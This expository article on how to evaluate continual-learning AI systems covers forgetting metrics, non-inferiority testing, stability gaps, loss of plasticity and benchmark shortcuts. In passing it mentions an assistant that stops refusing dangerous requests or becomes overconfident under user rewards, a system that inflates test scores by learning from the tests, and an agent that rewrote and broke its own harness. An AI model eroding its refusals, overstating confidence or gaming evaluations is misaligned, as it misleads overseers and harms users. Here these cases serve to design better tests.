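- SFT is ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers. SDFT also pulls the model towards its own earlier behaviour.
- GRPO and SDPO have the model produce several answers and train it to prefer the better ones.
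- Cartridges trains a small block of stored internal state that the model loads before each prompt. In-place TTT adjusts some of the weights for each input and then resets them.

The researchers trained each method in stages and tested it on material from earlier, current and later stages. They used four kinds of change.

| What changes | Task | Best results | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| The domain | Tool use, then finance, then biology | SDFT finished at or above its starting level in all three | GEPA lost almost its entire gain in finance after training on biology |
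| Individual facts | Wikipedia facts that changed between November 2025 and February 2026 | GRPO gained 1.6 points on average without losing unchanged facts | SDFT's score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 |
| A slow trend | Predicting from annual reports whether a share price will rise, 2015 to 2020 | SDFT reached about 62% on future years, and Cartridges stayed at 55–58% | GEPA, ACE and GRPO got worse on future years |
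| The agent's own surroundings | Chains of linked tasks in an email program | On three-step chains, ACE raised success from 32.4% to 46.5%, and SFT from 0% to 40% | Success was close to zero on ten-step chains |

No method did best in every case. SDFT's pull towards earlier behaviour helped it keep old skills but seemed to hinder it when facts changed. GRPO did well when each answer was clearly right or wrong, but badly on share prices, where a poor prediction often earns a reward by luck.

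Some of these results are weaker than they look. When the researchers removed trivial Wikipedia edits, such as a reformatted name, and gave partial credit, SDFT no longer damaged the model's knowledge of unchanged facts, but it didn't teach the model the new ones either. GRPO and SDPO scored about 0.22 on the last batch of changed facts, versus 0.17 for the untrained model. GEPA scored highest in the original version, at 0.24, but the researchers had rewarded it for its results on the validation questions, so it may have been tuned to the test. The scores of the weight-based methods may be too low, because they trained on 500 changed facts per batch and were tested on 50, and if those 50 weren't among the 500, the training didn't contain the answers.

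SDFT's 62% on share prices is also uncertain because it comes from only 50 test reports for 2020, the last future year available. It got 31 right, and someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 6% of the time.

The email tests compared only two methods, on models of different sizes. SFT trained agents on the successes of stronger models, so their improvement doesn't show that an agent can learn from its own work. Each chain also took place in one conversation, so an agent could remember its earlier steps from the context window alone.

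The finance result is the most informative one for the dispute over weights. GEPA never changed the model's weights, yet it lost what it had learned about finance because each stage rewrote the same instructions. Frozen weights therefore don't guarantee that learning persists. But none of the eight methods searches a large store of separate notes, which is what defenders of external memory usually have in mind, so the comparison doesn't show how such a store would have done. The ranking might also differ with larger models.

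### Dropping what has become false

Learning that lasts must also be open to revision. If the company converts all its old amounts to euros in March, the assistant should stop applying the rule about cents and keep everything else it learned, including the meaning of "st2". But it shouldn't necessarily delete the rule, because a spreadsheet exported in February would still have amounts in cents. The most useful note would be that the rule applied to the database until March.

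*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* recommends measuring how long a system takes to notice a change, how many steps it needs to recover, how long it repeats the old mistake, and how much damage it does to knowledge that is still correct. An invented example with two systems shows why the damage needs its own score. Of 100 test questions, 30 depend on the change. Before the change, both systems answered 66 of the other 70 correctly.

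| One week after the change | Affected questions (30) | Unaffected questions (70) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System E | 27 | 49 | 76 |
| System F | 21 | 65 | 86 |

E learns the change better than F, but it now gets wrong 17 unrelated questions that it used to answer correctly, compared with one for F. E would score higher on a test that covered only the new rule.

Memory benchmarks often test revision as another form of recall. LongMemEval-S, a widely used set of 500 questions about past conversations, includes 78 about facts that were later updated, which a system can answer by finding the latest statement. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) describes agents that recognise the newer information but still let the outdated version influence their advice. To catch this, testers have to give the agent a task that depends on the new information, as the manager's question did.

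Corrections at work are also more complicated than a single announced change. *Decision Context* (2026) notes that people may correct the same behaviour several times, in which case only the last version counts, and that many corrections have conditions, such as "for enterprise clients". It can also be unclear which cases a correction covers, which is why the assistant made its mistake with the payroll database.

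Some apparent corrections are wrong. *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026) borrows a design from psychology in which an established memory competes with a legitimate update and a later distractor. In the office, the update would be a notice from the database team, and the distractor might be a remark from a colleague who thinks returns have a new code but isn't sure. A system that always trusts the latest message would accept both. The paper recommends making a fact confirmed by several interactions harder to overwrite than one mentioned once.

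Finally, a successful revision to a memory doesn't always show that the memory is worth having. *After the Fix* (2026) recommends counting the failures that a revision repairs, the earlier successes that it keeps, and the successes that a system starting fresh would not achieve. Suppose that correcting the note about cents lets the assistant answer twelve questions it had been getting wrong since March. If a copy with no notes also answers them correctly, the correction has only repaired damage that the old note caused.

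## How is forgetting measured, and how little is acceptable?

To detect forgetting, testers have to measure the office assistant's existing abilities before a new lesson and again afterwards. Tests of the lesson alone can't show whether the assistant has got worse at writing letters.

### A table of scores

*Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) introduced the standard method. A system learns several tasks in order, and after each one the testers score it on every task. The results form a table in which R(i,j) is the score on task j after the system has learned task i. The table below shows invented scores for an assistant that retrains its weights on three databases.

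| After learning | Orders | Stock | Payroll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| Stock | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.35 |
| Payroll | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.86 |

Each column shows how performance on one task changed over time. Learning the stock database improved performance on orders a little, and learning payroll then reduced it a lot. The three scores at the upper right were measured before the assistant had learned the task being tested, and researchers use scores like these to calculate forward transfer.

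The average final accuracy is the mean of the bottom row, (0.60 + 0.80 + 0.86)/3 = 0.753. Backward transfer compares each final score with the score just after the system learned that task:

$$\mathrm{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\left(R_{T,i} - R_{i,i}\right) = \frac{(0.60-0.90)+(0.80-0.88)}{2} = -0.19$$

The sum leaves out the last task because no task follows it. A positive result would mean that later learning had improved performance on the earlier tasks.

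*Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues, 2018) proposed measuring forgetting from the best earlier score instead. The loss on orders is then 0.94 − 0.60 = 0.34, and the average over orders and stock is 0.21. This version counts the loss of improvements made after the original training. It also exaggerates forgetting when scores are noisy, because the best of several scores is usually a lucky one, as in the earlier example of the ten memory settings.

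A system that never learns anything has nothing to forget, so neither measure is enough alone. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato gave each of 20 image tasks its own small network. Backward transfer was zero, but average accuracy was only 0.56, compared with 0.86 for their own method. Chaudhry and colleagues therefore also measure "intransigence", how far a system's score on a new task falls below that of a reference model trained on data from all the tasks together. If the assistant scored 0.86 on payroll and the reference model scored 0.91, the assistant's intransigence there would be 0.05.

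### Abilities that nobody listed

The table has one column for each task in the sequence, so it covers everything a small network can do if it has learned only those tasks. But a pretrained language model can already translate Portuguese, explain a tax form and decline to help with a burglary before it is given its first database. The table leaves out those abilities, so the model could lose all of them and still have a backward transfer of zero.

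Adding a general benchmark helps, though an average score can hide a lot of forgetting. If a model's accuracy on a 1,000-question test falls from 80% to 78%, it may have lost 20 correct answers and gained none, or lost 90 and gained 70. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, point out that knowing one US president doesn't make up for forgetting another. They count the questions that go from right to wrong separately from those that go from wrong to right.

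Some of those changes are due to guessing. If a model guesses evenly whenever it doesn't know the answer, the share of questions that go from right to wrong by luck is

$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,\left(1-a_{\text{post}}\right)$$

where $a_{\text{pre}}$ and $a_{\text{post}}$ are the accuracies before and after, and k is the number of choices. Here that is (0.20/3) × 0.22, or about 15 questions in 1,000, so about 75 of the 90 losses are more than luck. The correction doesn't cover the randomness in how a model writes out its reasoning. Testers can estimate that by running the starting model twice and counting how many answers change. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test of this kind, which compares two samples of the same model.

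A model can also give a wrong answer even though it has retained the knowledge. When Harmon and colleagues asked coding models simple factual questions, such as who was president, the replies could continue into computer code, which made the answers hard to extract. Showing the models a few examples first reduced the problem. A user who asks without giving examples still gets a worse answer, but the developer may be able to fix this without teaching the model the fact again.

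### What a retention battery should contain

A retention battery is a broad set of tests of earlier abilities. Testers repeat the same tests after each stage of learning. For the office assistant, the battery might have these parts.

| Part | What testers measure | How the office could damage it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and reasoning | Answers in many subjects, including rare facts | Training on sales data overwrites some history |
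| Following instructions | Whether replies have the requested format, length and language | It adds database queries to ordinary letters |
| Other skills | Programming, translation, long documents, use of tools | It writes all code in the company's old style |
| Refusals | Whether it refuses dangerous requests and answers harmless ones | Staff reward every completed request, so it stops refusing |
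| Honesty | Whether it admits gaps and reports its own failures | It learns that a confident figure ends the conversation |
| Calibration | Whether answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time | It becomes surer of everything |
| Lessons since release | Earlier local knowledge, such as the meaning of "st2" | Payroll rules replace rules about orders |

Accuracy tests can't detect a change in calibration. Suppose the assistant used to say it was 60% sure of its hardest answers and got 60% of them right. After an update it still gets 60% right but says it is 95% sure, so the staff will check fewer of its wrong answers.

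Tests of forgetting also need to cover a wide range of knowledge. Harmon and colleagues used 12 benchmarks covering nearly 100 subject areas. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, often improved performance in mathematics, but the largest losses were in culture and general knowledge, which mathematics problems alone would have missed.

Tests of refusals and honesty are less common in this research, although Chen and colleagues treat safety constraints as something a model has to keep through later training. Harmon and colleagues also review an earlier study in which further pre-training damaged a model's alignment as well as its capabilities.

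### Why "no significant drop" is weak evidence

Developers often report that an update caused no significant drop in performance, but the fewer questions they test, the more likely they are to miss a real drop. Suppose the assistant answers 80 of 100 questions correctly before an update and 74 of another 100 afterwards. The difference is not statistically significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 18 points to a gain of about 6, so the data can't rule out serious damage.

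*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) explains that a non-significant result is expected if two systems are equally good, but also if the test was too small to detect a difference. Medical researchers have mistaken such results for evidence of equivalence. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 studies from the 1990s that investigated or claimed equivalence between treatments. In 67% of them, the claim rested on a non-significant difference.

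A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the developer. Testers choose a margin, the largest loss they would accept, and presume that the loss is at least that large. They conclude that the system has kept the ability only if the whole confidence interval for the change lies above the negative margin. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) describes a trial of lower doses and shorter courses of an antibiotic for children with pneumonia. The margin was 8 percentage points. The main result was a difference of 0.1 points, with a 90% interval from −3.8 to +3.9, so the treatment passed. The assistant would fail with that margin, because its interval includes a loss of 18 points.

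Small margins require a lot of questions. If testers give the old and new versions separate sets of questions, each set needs about

$$n = \frac{2p(1-p)\,(z_{0.95}+z_{0.90})^2}{\delta^2}$$

questions, where p is the accuracy and δ is the margin. The value $z_{0.95}$ = 1.645 limits to 5% the chance of passing a system whose loss equals the margin. The value $z_{0.90}$ = 1.282 gives a system that has lost nothing a 90% chance of passing. For an accuracy of 80%, the formula gives the middle column below.

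| Largest acceptable loss | Separate questions, per version | Same questions for both versions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 27,400 | 6,850 |
| 2 points | 6,850 | 1,710 |
| 5 points | 1,100 | 270 |

The last column shows how much testers save by giving both versions the same questions, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends. A hard question is usually hard for both versions, so much of the variation in difficulty cancels out. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) explains this through the variance of the difference:

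$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B) = \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)$$

The more strongly the two versions' results correlate, the larger the covariance and the smaller the uncertainty. In the formula for n, testers can replace 2p(1−p), which is 0.32 here, with the share of questions that only one of the versions gets right. The table assumes a share of 8%, which cuts the number of questions needed to a quarter. A heavily retrained model might differ from its earlier version on 20% of questions, in which case testers would need about 17,100 questions to rule out a one-point loss.

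The test questions have to be different from one another. Testers learn much less from ten paraphrases of one question than from ten different questions, because a model that misses one paraphrase will probably miss the others.

### Choosing the margin

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) defines the margin as the largest difference that doesn't matter in practice, fixed before anyone sees the data. Otherwise, a developer who already knows the result can choose a margin that the system passes. The paper uses 2 points for accuracy and recommends a smaller margin where mistakes are more serious. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026), which tests compressed programming models on 542 tasks, acknowledges that it chose its 3-point margin after seeing the data. In medicine, *Superiority and non-inferiority* suggests asking doctors and patients what the smallest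 important difference would be. The company could ask its staff and customers the same question.

No single margin suits every test in the battery. The company may not care if the assistant gets 5 points worse at film trivia. But if the original version helps with one dangerous request in 1,000, a margin of one percentage point would allow the new version to help with almost 11 in 1,000. The limit for refusals should be much stricter, and testers will need far more requests to check it.

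When each part of a battery has its own margin, a system that has lost nothing is more likely to fail at least one part by chance. With ten independent parts and a 90% chance of passing each, it will pass all ten only 35% of the time. Raising the chance for each part to 99% raises the overall chance to about 90%, but with a two-point margin and the same 8% disagreement, this takes about 3,150 questions per part instead of 1,710.

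Testers should also compare each new version with the original release. If the assistant retrains every night and is allowed to lose up to one point compared with the night before, it could lose almost 30 points in a month without failing a test.

### Losses between tests

The timing of tests can also hide forgetting. In *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022) tested image classifiers after every training update, not just at the end of each task. In one experiment, a network learned 100 kinds of picture in 20 groups while also training on stored examples from earlier groups. Its average accuracy at the end was 32.9%, but its lowest accuracy on each earlier group during training averaged 0.5%, so at some point it had lost nearly everything it had learned about each group. The researchers call this temporary loss the stability gap. When they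 tested only every thousand updates, the average low was 3.6%, because they missed the worst moments. The gap was larger when consecutive tasks were less alike.

A stability gap does no harm if a developer trains a copy in private and releases it after the old abilities have recovered, but it matters a great deal for an assistant that answers customers while its weights are changing. Testers should therefore run the test battery on the versions customers use and report the lowest score along with the final one.

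Similar losses occur in language models. In *Overcoming Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning with Evolution Strategies*, Schweighofer, Hayes and colleagues (2026) studied a training method that makes many slightly altered copies of a model, scores them on a new task, and moves the weights towards the copies that did best. When they trained a model with 3 billion weights on arithmetic puzzles, its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, fell by 8 points over the first 300 steps but returned to its original level by the end of training.

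*LLM Fine-Tuning Doesn't Have to Mean Forgetting* (2026), a summary by Cognizant, where most of the researchers work, describes the loss as temporary drift. Accuracy recovered in the run the researchers plotted, but over three runs HellaSwag accuracy was still down by an average of 8.2 points at the end, with a standard deviation of 9.0. If the plotted run is one of the three, the other two lost about 12 points on average. A developer therefore can't count on recovery.

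Schweighofer and colleagues think the main cause of the forgetting is a random walk. Weight changes that don't affect performance on the puzzles can still affect other abilities, and nothing in the training reverses them. In theory, the expected squared distance the weights drift is $\alpha^2 T d/N$, where α is the step size, T the number of steps, d the number of weights and N the number of copies. More copies should therefore reduce both the drift and the forgetting. With 30 copies, the average loss on earlier tasks was 5.2 points, and with 256 there was no average loss.

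Researchers disagree about how much models forget when trained with evolution strategies, partly because they measure different things. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reports a progressive loss of earlier skills but tracks only one earlier task. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) criticises that evidence as too narrow and finds that performance on other tasks generally holds up. Some of its results count a question as solved if any of 32 attempts is right. A model that used to answer a question correctly every time but now does so one time in ten would still have a 97% chance of getting credit. This measure shows whether some of the ability remains, but most users ask only once. The paper also reports single-attempt results, in which average accuracy on non-mathematical tests rose in its harder setting.

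### Losing the ability to learn

A system can also keep its old abilities but gradually become unable to gain new ones. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained networks on thousands of tasks in sequence, each of which was to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as cats and houses. The tasks stayed equally hard on average, so a falling score meant a network was learning less well. Networks got up to 88% of test pictures right on the early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did about as badly as a linear network, a much simpler kind of model, or worse.

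In a second experiment, a network learned 100 kinds of picture, five at a time. The task got harder as kinds were added, so the researchers measured loss of plasticity by comparing the network with a new one trained from scratch on the same kinds. The older network was ahead at first but finished 5% less accurate. Penalising large weights often helped. The researchers' own method, which keeps resetting a small fraction of little-used units to random values, worked best overall.

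Tests of old abilities wouldn't detect loss of plasticity, so a retention battery should include a short learning task. At each stage, testers can give the same small database and ten corrections to a copy of the current assistant and a copy of the original release. If the original then answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and the current version answers 60, a year of learning has made the assistant a worse learner. The database has to be new each time, or the current version may already know it.

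Dohare and colleagues worked with networks far smaller than a modern language model, because repeating the experiments on large ones would have cost too much. Lampinen notes that common techniques, including layer normalisation and weight decay, which keeps weights small, can greatly reduce loss of plasticity. Dohare and colleagues also found that weight decay helped, but normalisation made the problem worse in their networks. Artificially sudden changes of task, which Lampinen mentions as a possible cause, can't be the whole explanation, because one of Dohare and colleagues' experiments had no change of task. In it, a simulated robot ant learning to walk on a surface with constant friction improved for about 3 million steps, then got worse until it was failing every attempt by 20 million steps.

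### Is forgetting still a serious problem?

Lampinen argues that scale and pre-training have made interference between old and new learning a much smaller problem. Language models go through several different stages of training, from predicting web text to reinforcement learning, and this wouldn't work if each stage wiped out what the model learned in the one before. Wider networks forget less, partly because different tasks push their weights in less conflicting directions. Pre-trained models forget less than models trained from scratch, and this advantage grows with model size. Even when performance on an old task falls, much of the knowledge often remains, and retraining the output layers can recover it. Lampinen doesn't claim that the problem has gone, but he thinks the greater weakness is that models don't build well enough on what they already know.

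Harmon and colleagues' results mostly support him. They compared nearly 30 trained models with their starting points and generally found low to moderate forgetting, usually less in larger models. But their review also includes a study in which fine-tuning on successive tasks lowered scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, by about 10%, with more forgetting in larger models. Schweighofer and colleagues found no significant effect of size between 1.5 and 7 billion weights, although we can't conclude much about the largest models from such a narrow range. They also found forgetting with a method other than evolution strategies. When they trained a model on logic problems with GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, its performance on school mathematics dropped sharply.

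Lampinen's argument from the success of commercial training shows that experts can keep forgetting under control, but it doesn't show that a system can do so by itself after release. Engineers choose the data for each stage, test the results, and can discard a run that damages the model. The office assistant would learn from whatever its users typed that day, perhaps with nobody checking.

### Forgetting with the notes intact

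An assistant can forget even if its weights don't change, because new notes can push an old one out of the search results. If the software shows the assistant only the five best matches for "sales in 2015", the note about cents might rank second at first but ninth after 300 notes about sales in other databases are added. The assistant would then no longer see the note, even though it's still stored.

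Testers can use the same score table here and add another test. If the score on orders has fallen from 0.90 to 0.60, they can put the old note directly into the context window and try again. If the score rises to 0.88, about 28 of the 30 lost points came from failing to find the note, so the developer should fix the search. If the score stays at 0.60, the assistant is failing to use the note, or something else has gone wrong.

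The damage can also be in the software around the model. *SEAGym* (2026) describes an agent that could rewrite its own harness. One version broke the code that passes messages to the model, and the agent succeeded on only 1 of 20 current tasks. After that code was repaired, it succeeded on 10. The agent still had the knowledge needed for those tasks, although its scores looked like catastrophic forgetting.

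In *HarnessX* (2026), an automatic process revised the harness around GPT-5.4 over 15 rounds, using 103 general assistant tasks. The final success rate was 24.3 percentage points below the peak. Perhaps 7 or 8 of those points could come from taking the best of 15 noisy rounds as the peak, so most of the loss was probably real. When the process kept several versions of the harness and sent each task to the version with the best record on that kind of task, the final score equalled the peak. Retention tests run on GPT-5.4 alone would not have detected the decline, because the model never changed.

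## Which shortcuts give a good score without the ability?

HarnessX avoided forgetting by keeping several versions of its harness and sending each task to the version that suited it. That works only if something recognises which kind of task has arrived. For years, researchers tested continual learning on image-classification benchmarks, where they often told the system which kind of task it had. Methods that depended on being told seemed to have solved forgetting when they hadn't.

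### Three questions about the same digits

Split MNIST is a standard small benchmark made from 70,000 pictures of handwritten digits. A network learns five tasks in order, first telling 0 from 1, then 2 from 3, and so on up to 8 and 9, without going back to earlier pairs. Researchers then test it on all ten digits.

*Three scenarios for continual learning* (van de Ven and Tolias, 2019) describes three ways to test such a network. In task-incremental learning, testers tell the network which pair a picture comes from, so when it gets a 7 it only has to choose between 6 and 7. In domain-incremental learning, they don't reveal the pair, but the network only has to say whether the digit is the first or second of its pair (here, whether it is even or odd). In class-incremental learning, the network has to name the digit without being told the pair.

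They compared many methods in all three settings, including elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a well-known form of regularisation. After each task, EWC estimates how important every weight is to that task. When it trains on the next task, it minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \hat\theta_i)^2$$

where $\hat\theta_i$ is the value of weight i after the old task, $F_i$ is its estimated importance, and λ sets the strength of the protection. Changing an important weight is therefore costly, while unimportant weights can change freely. The table gives average accuracy over 20 runs.

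| Setting | Question about a picture of a 7 | No protection | EWC | Training on all digits together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | Is this a 6 or a 7? | 87.2% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| Domain-incremental | Is this the first or second digit of its pair? | 59.2% | 64.0% | 98.4% |
| Class-incremental | Which digit is this? | 19.9% | 20.0% | 97.9% |

In the class-incremental setting, EWC scored about 20%, no better than an unprotected network. A network that recognised only 8 and 9 would get the same score, so EWC had kept almost nothing it could use about the other eight digits. Methods that trained on stored or generated pictures of old digits scored between 91% and 95%, so the task wasn't too hard.

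Telling the network which pair of digits an image comes from greatly raises its score. With that information, it scored 87.2% without any protection against forgetting. EWC raised this to 98.6%, closing most of the remaining gap to 99.7%. But someone who sees only the 98.6% would probably assume that the network can tell all ten digits apart.

Researchers also had trouble comparing their results. Some papers reported that EWC worked well, and others that it failed badly. Van de Ven and Tolias showed that both could be right, even about the same sequence of tasks, if the testers had asked different questions.

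### Five requirements for a fair test

A year earlier, *Towards Robust Evaluations of Continual Learning* (Farquhar and Gal, 2018) had argued that the usual experiments made methods like EWC look better than they were. It proposed five requirements for tests and asked researchers to state openly any that a test doesn't meet. The last column below adds an example of how each shortcut could work with a language model today.

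| Requirement | Shortcut it closes | Possible form in a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Later tasks resemble earlier ones | The tasks are too different to confuse | Teaching law, then chemistry, instead of two databases with similar columns |
| All tasks share the same outputs | Each task has its own set of possible answers | Separate answer menus for orders and payroll |
| Nobody names the task during the test | The system is told which skill to use | A hand-written router that picks a separately trained module |
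| No free retraining on old tasks | The system relearns old material before the test | Adding all old queries to each night's training without saying so |
| More than two tasks | A method that copes with one earlier task passes | A single comparison before and after fine-tuning |

The first requirement rules out a popular benchmark called permuted MNIST, in which each new task scrambles the pixels of all the pictures in a new way. A scrambled 7 looks nothing like an ordinary 1, so the network is unlikely to confuse new pictures with old ones. In real environments, new inputs are rarely so different from old ones. EWC scored 94.3% on permuted MNIST in the domain-incremental setting, compared with 64.0% on split MNIST.

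Farquhar and Gal tested what happens when an experiment breaks each rule. On split MNIST with all five rules in force, EWC and a related method could classify only the latest pair of digits. When the researchers kept the training the same but let the networks choose only between the two digits in the correct pair during the test, all the methods did well. The networks could still tell 0 from 1, but they couldn't tell that an image belonged to that pair.

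Breaking the rule against retraining made less difference, since EWC-like methods still did badly when the networks went through the five tasks several times. At least in this experiment, the rule matters more for privacy and cost than for exposing weak methods.

Researchers keep writing lists of requirements for continual learning. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* counts five requirements in one earlier list and seven in another, then proposes ten of its own. A longer list makes it easier for a developer to mention only the requirements that a system meets.

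### A router for the office

The most common modern equivalent of naming the pair is probably a router. Developers can freeze a language model and train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, for each new task. Suppose the office assistant has separate adapters for orders, stock and payroll, and an engineer writes a router that sends any question containing the word "salary" to the payroll adapter. Learning payroll can't damage the orders adapter, so a test of forgetting will show no loss.

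The engineer has done part of the learning by deciding what the tasks are and how to recognise them, though the product may still be excellent. The question "What did we pay Martin in May?" contains no keyword for the router to match, and Martin could be an employee or a supplier. A question about whether overtime rises when stock runs low needs two adapters. When the company adds a fourth database, the router won't send questions to it until someone writes another rule.

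Testers can find out how much the router contributes by mixing questions from all the databases, removing any labels, and including some questions that need more than one database. A system that learns the routing from its own experience deserves credit for it. If people wrote the routing rules, the developer should claim only that the system keeps separate skills when people specify where to use them.

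### GDumb

In Farquhar and Gal's experiments, one method did much better on split MNIST when it could keep 40 pictures from each task. Its success seemed to come entirely from those pictures, not from protecting its weights. *GDumb* (Prabhu, Torr and Dokania, 2020) took this reliance on stored pictures to its extreme.

GDumb stands for "Greedy Sampler and Dumb Learner". The sampler stores up to a fixed number of pictures and keeps the classes as balanced as it can. With room for 1,000 pictures, it would hold 100 of each class after ten classes and ten of each after a hundred. When a new class arrives and the memory is full, the sampler removes pictures from the largest class to make room. After each task, the learner trains a network from scratch on the stored pictures alone.

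GDumb discards the old network every time, so it does nothing to protect the knowledge in it. It still beat many methods designed for continual learning, including some in the settings they were designed for.

A benchmark on which GDumb wins can't show that a rival's network accumulates knowledge, because a network can score just as well without doing so. *Random Representations Outperform Online Continually Learned Representations* (2024) raised a similar doubt about the features that networks learn. It found that random features of the raw pixels, which involve no training, consistently beat features learned with online continual learning methods.

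If behaviour is the standard, GDumb does keep its old classes. But it begins each round with random weights, so it never gets faster at learning, and it can't use a new picture until it has retrained. A benchmark that scores only accuracy after each task doesn't penalise either weakness. GDumb also can't be used where the rules forbid storing data. *FETCH* (2024), which combines GDumb's approach with compressed storage, mentions licensing and privacy as reasons why developers can't always keep the original pictures. GDumb's results don't show that the other methods learn nothing, that continual learning is easy, or that storing examples is cheating.

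A language-model developer could take this shortcut by logging every query and, each month, fine-tuning a fresh copy of the original model on a sample of the log. A developer who claims that an assistant builds on its earlier learning should compare it with a copy trained this way. If the copy does equally well with the same log and the same amount of computation, the log is enough to explain the result.

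### Settings chosen with hindsight

A network's results depend heavily on the settings people choose for training, such as the size of each weight change or the value of λ in EWC. EWC did well in the task-incremental scenario partly because van de Ven and Tolias searched a much wider range of λ than other researchers had, and selected values several orders of magnitude larger than usual.

Researchers usually run a method through the whole sequence of tasks with many different settings, then report the result for the best one. A system in use goes through the sequence only once, so nobody can choose its settings by checking how much it later forgets. *A continual learning survey* (2019) warned that this kind of tuning could produce overoptimistic results, and *Online Continual Learning in Image Classification* (2021) repeated the warning.

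*Hyperparameters in Continual Learning* (Cha and Cho, 2024) lists many papers that tuned their methods' settings directly on the test data. To measure the effect, Cha and Cho ran more than 8,000 experiments in which they chose each method's settings on one set of pictures and tested the method on a sequence with the same structure but different pictures. In one experiment, they tuned the methods on 100 kinds of picture, and the newer methods generally did better on these, as their papers had claimed. But when tested with the same settings on another 100 kinds from the same collection, FOSTER and MEMO, both from 2022, did worse than several methods from 2019 and 2020. DER, from 2021, did well on both sets, but its network grows with every task.

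Lee, Hellan and colleagues (2024), in *Hyperparameter Selection in Continual Learning*, found a much smaller effect. They compared settings chosen using the whole sequence of tasks with settings chosen using only the first. Across five methods and four standard datasets, using only the first task lowered scores by an average of 0.62 percentage points in class-incremental learning and 0.91 in task-incremental learning. It gave a better result in about half of the class-incremental comparisons. The largest drop was 5.8 points, for DER++ on pictures of everyday objects.

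The two studies may disagree because some methods have more settings to tune. Lee and colleagues tuned one to three settings per method, with three only for DER++. Cha and Cho tuned about a dozen for FOSTER, which leaves more room for tuning in hindsight to raise the score. The tasks in standard benchmarks are also very alike, so a researcher may learn most of what they need to know about the later tasks from the first. A company's databases probably differ more from one another.

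According to Cha and Cho, researchers use similar procedures with language models. For an agent, the settings include the wording of its instructions. In Continual Learning Bench, for example, the database changes after question 20. A developer who knew this could tell the agent to recheck the column names every twenty questions. That instruction gives the agent information about when the change will come, even though it looks like ordinary good practice. Outsiders can remove this advantage by supplying a new sequence with the changes at different points.

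### Unlimited computation

Many older benchmarks limited how many examples a method could store but not how much computation it could use. This helped GDumb, which can train a whole network after every task. In *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning*, Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues (2023) instead let every method store all the data it had received but gave each the same amount of computation at every step. All three of GDumb's creators worked on the paper, which calls GDumb "degenerate but well-performing".

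The researchers tested the methods on large streams of photographs, usually in 20 steps. None of the more elaborate methods consistently beat a baseline that trained on a random or class-balanced sample of everything stored so far. Distillation, for example, trains the new network partly to imitate the old one. Running both networks takes extra computation, so a distillation method could make only 267 updates in the time the baseline made 400.

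The best-known distillation losses did much worse than the baseline on landmark photographs presented in the order people had uploaded them. One finished 11.4 percentage points behind with a computation budget equal to 40 baseline updates per step, and 3.9 points behind with a budget equal to 400. A benchmark with no limit on computation could therefore make the two methods look almost equally good, even though the baseline is far better for a system that has to keep up with a fast stream.

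These results are limited because researchers designed many of the losing methods for situations where a system can store only a few old examples. Distillation helps less when all the old examples are available, but it could still be the better choice for a hospital that has to delete its patients' records.

The same problem arises when a language-model agent reprocesses its entire history every night, so a test of such an agent also needs the equal-computation control.

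### When storing and retraining are legitimate

Some researchers object to rules against storing data. *Continual Learning* (2020), which studies methods that replay old examples, argues that prohibitions that don't reflect real constraints harm the field. A company that can legally keep its queries gains nothing from an assistant that has to work without them.

The costs often support this view. Prabhu and colleagues calculated that storing the whole of CLEAR, a large continual learning benchmark, would cost no more than six cents a month, while one training run on it would cost around $100. At those prices it makes sense to keep the data, but retraining on all of it gets more expensive as the data accumulates. If the office assistant retrains every week on all its queries so far, it will process 1 + 2 + … + 52 = 1,378 weeks' worth of queries in its first year, compared with 52 if it trains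 only on each week's new queries.

The developer can still make a strong claim by stating these conditions. For the office assistant, the claim might be: "The assistant stores every query and retrains on all of them each Sunday. Retraining took 900 hours on one processor in the first year. The assistant now correctly answers 85% of questions about four databases, without being told which database a question concerns." A buyer with cheap computing and permission to keep the data could rely on this claim. A hospital that must delete its records every month would need a different test, in which the assistant loses access to the old queries before the next round of training.

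## How can outsiders verify the claim over months?

Unlike a frozen model, a system that learns continually also learns from its tests. Suppose outsiders ask the office assistant the same 100 questions every month. If it keeps notes on its work, it may find its earlier answers there the second time. Even if nobody tells it which answers were right, a question about sales in 2015 can prompt it to investigate the old amounts before the next test. Its score could rise from 40 to 60 although it had learned nothing from the staff.

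### Testing a copy

As with learning curves, the remedy is to save the assistant's state, test a copy and then discard the copy. The copy can also learn during the test, so testers should restore the saved state before each question. Otherwise, an earlier question might give away the answer to a later one.

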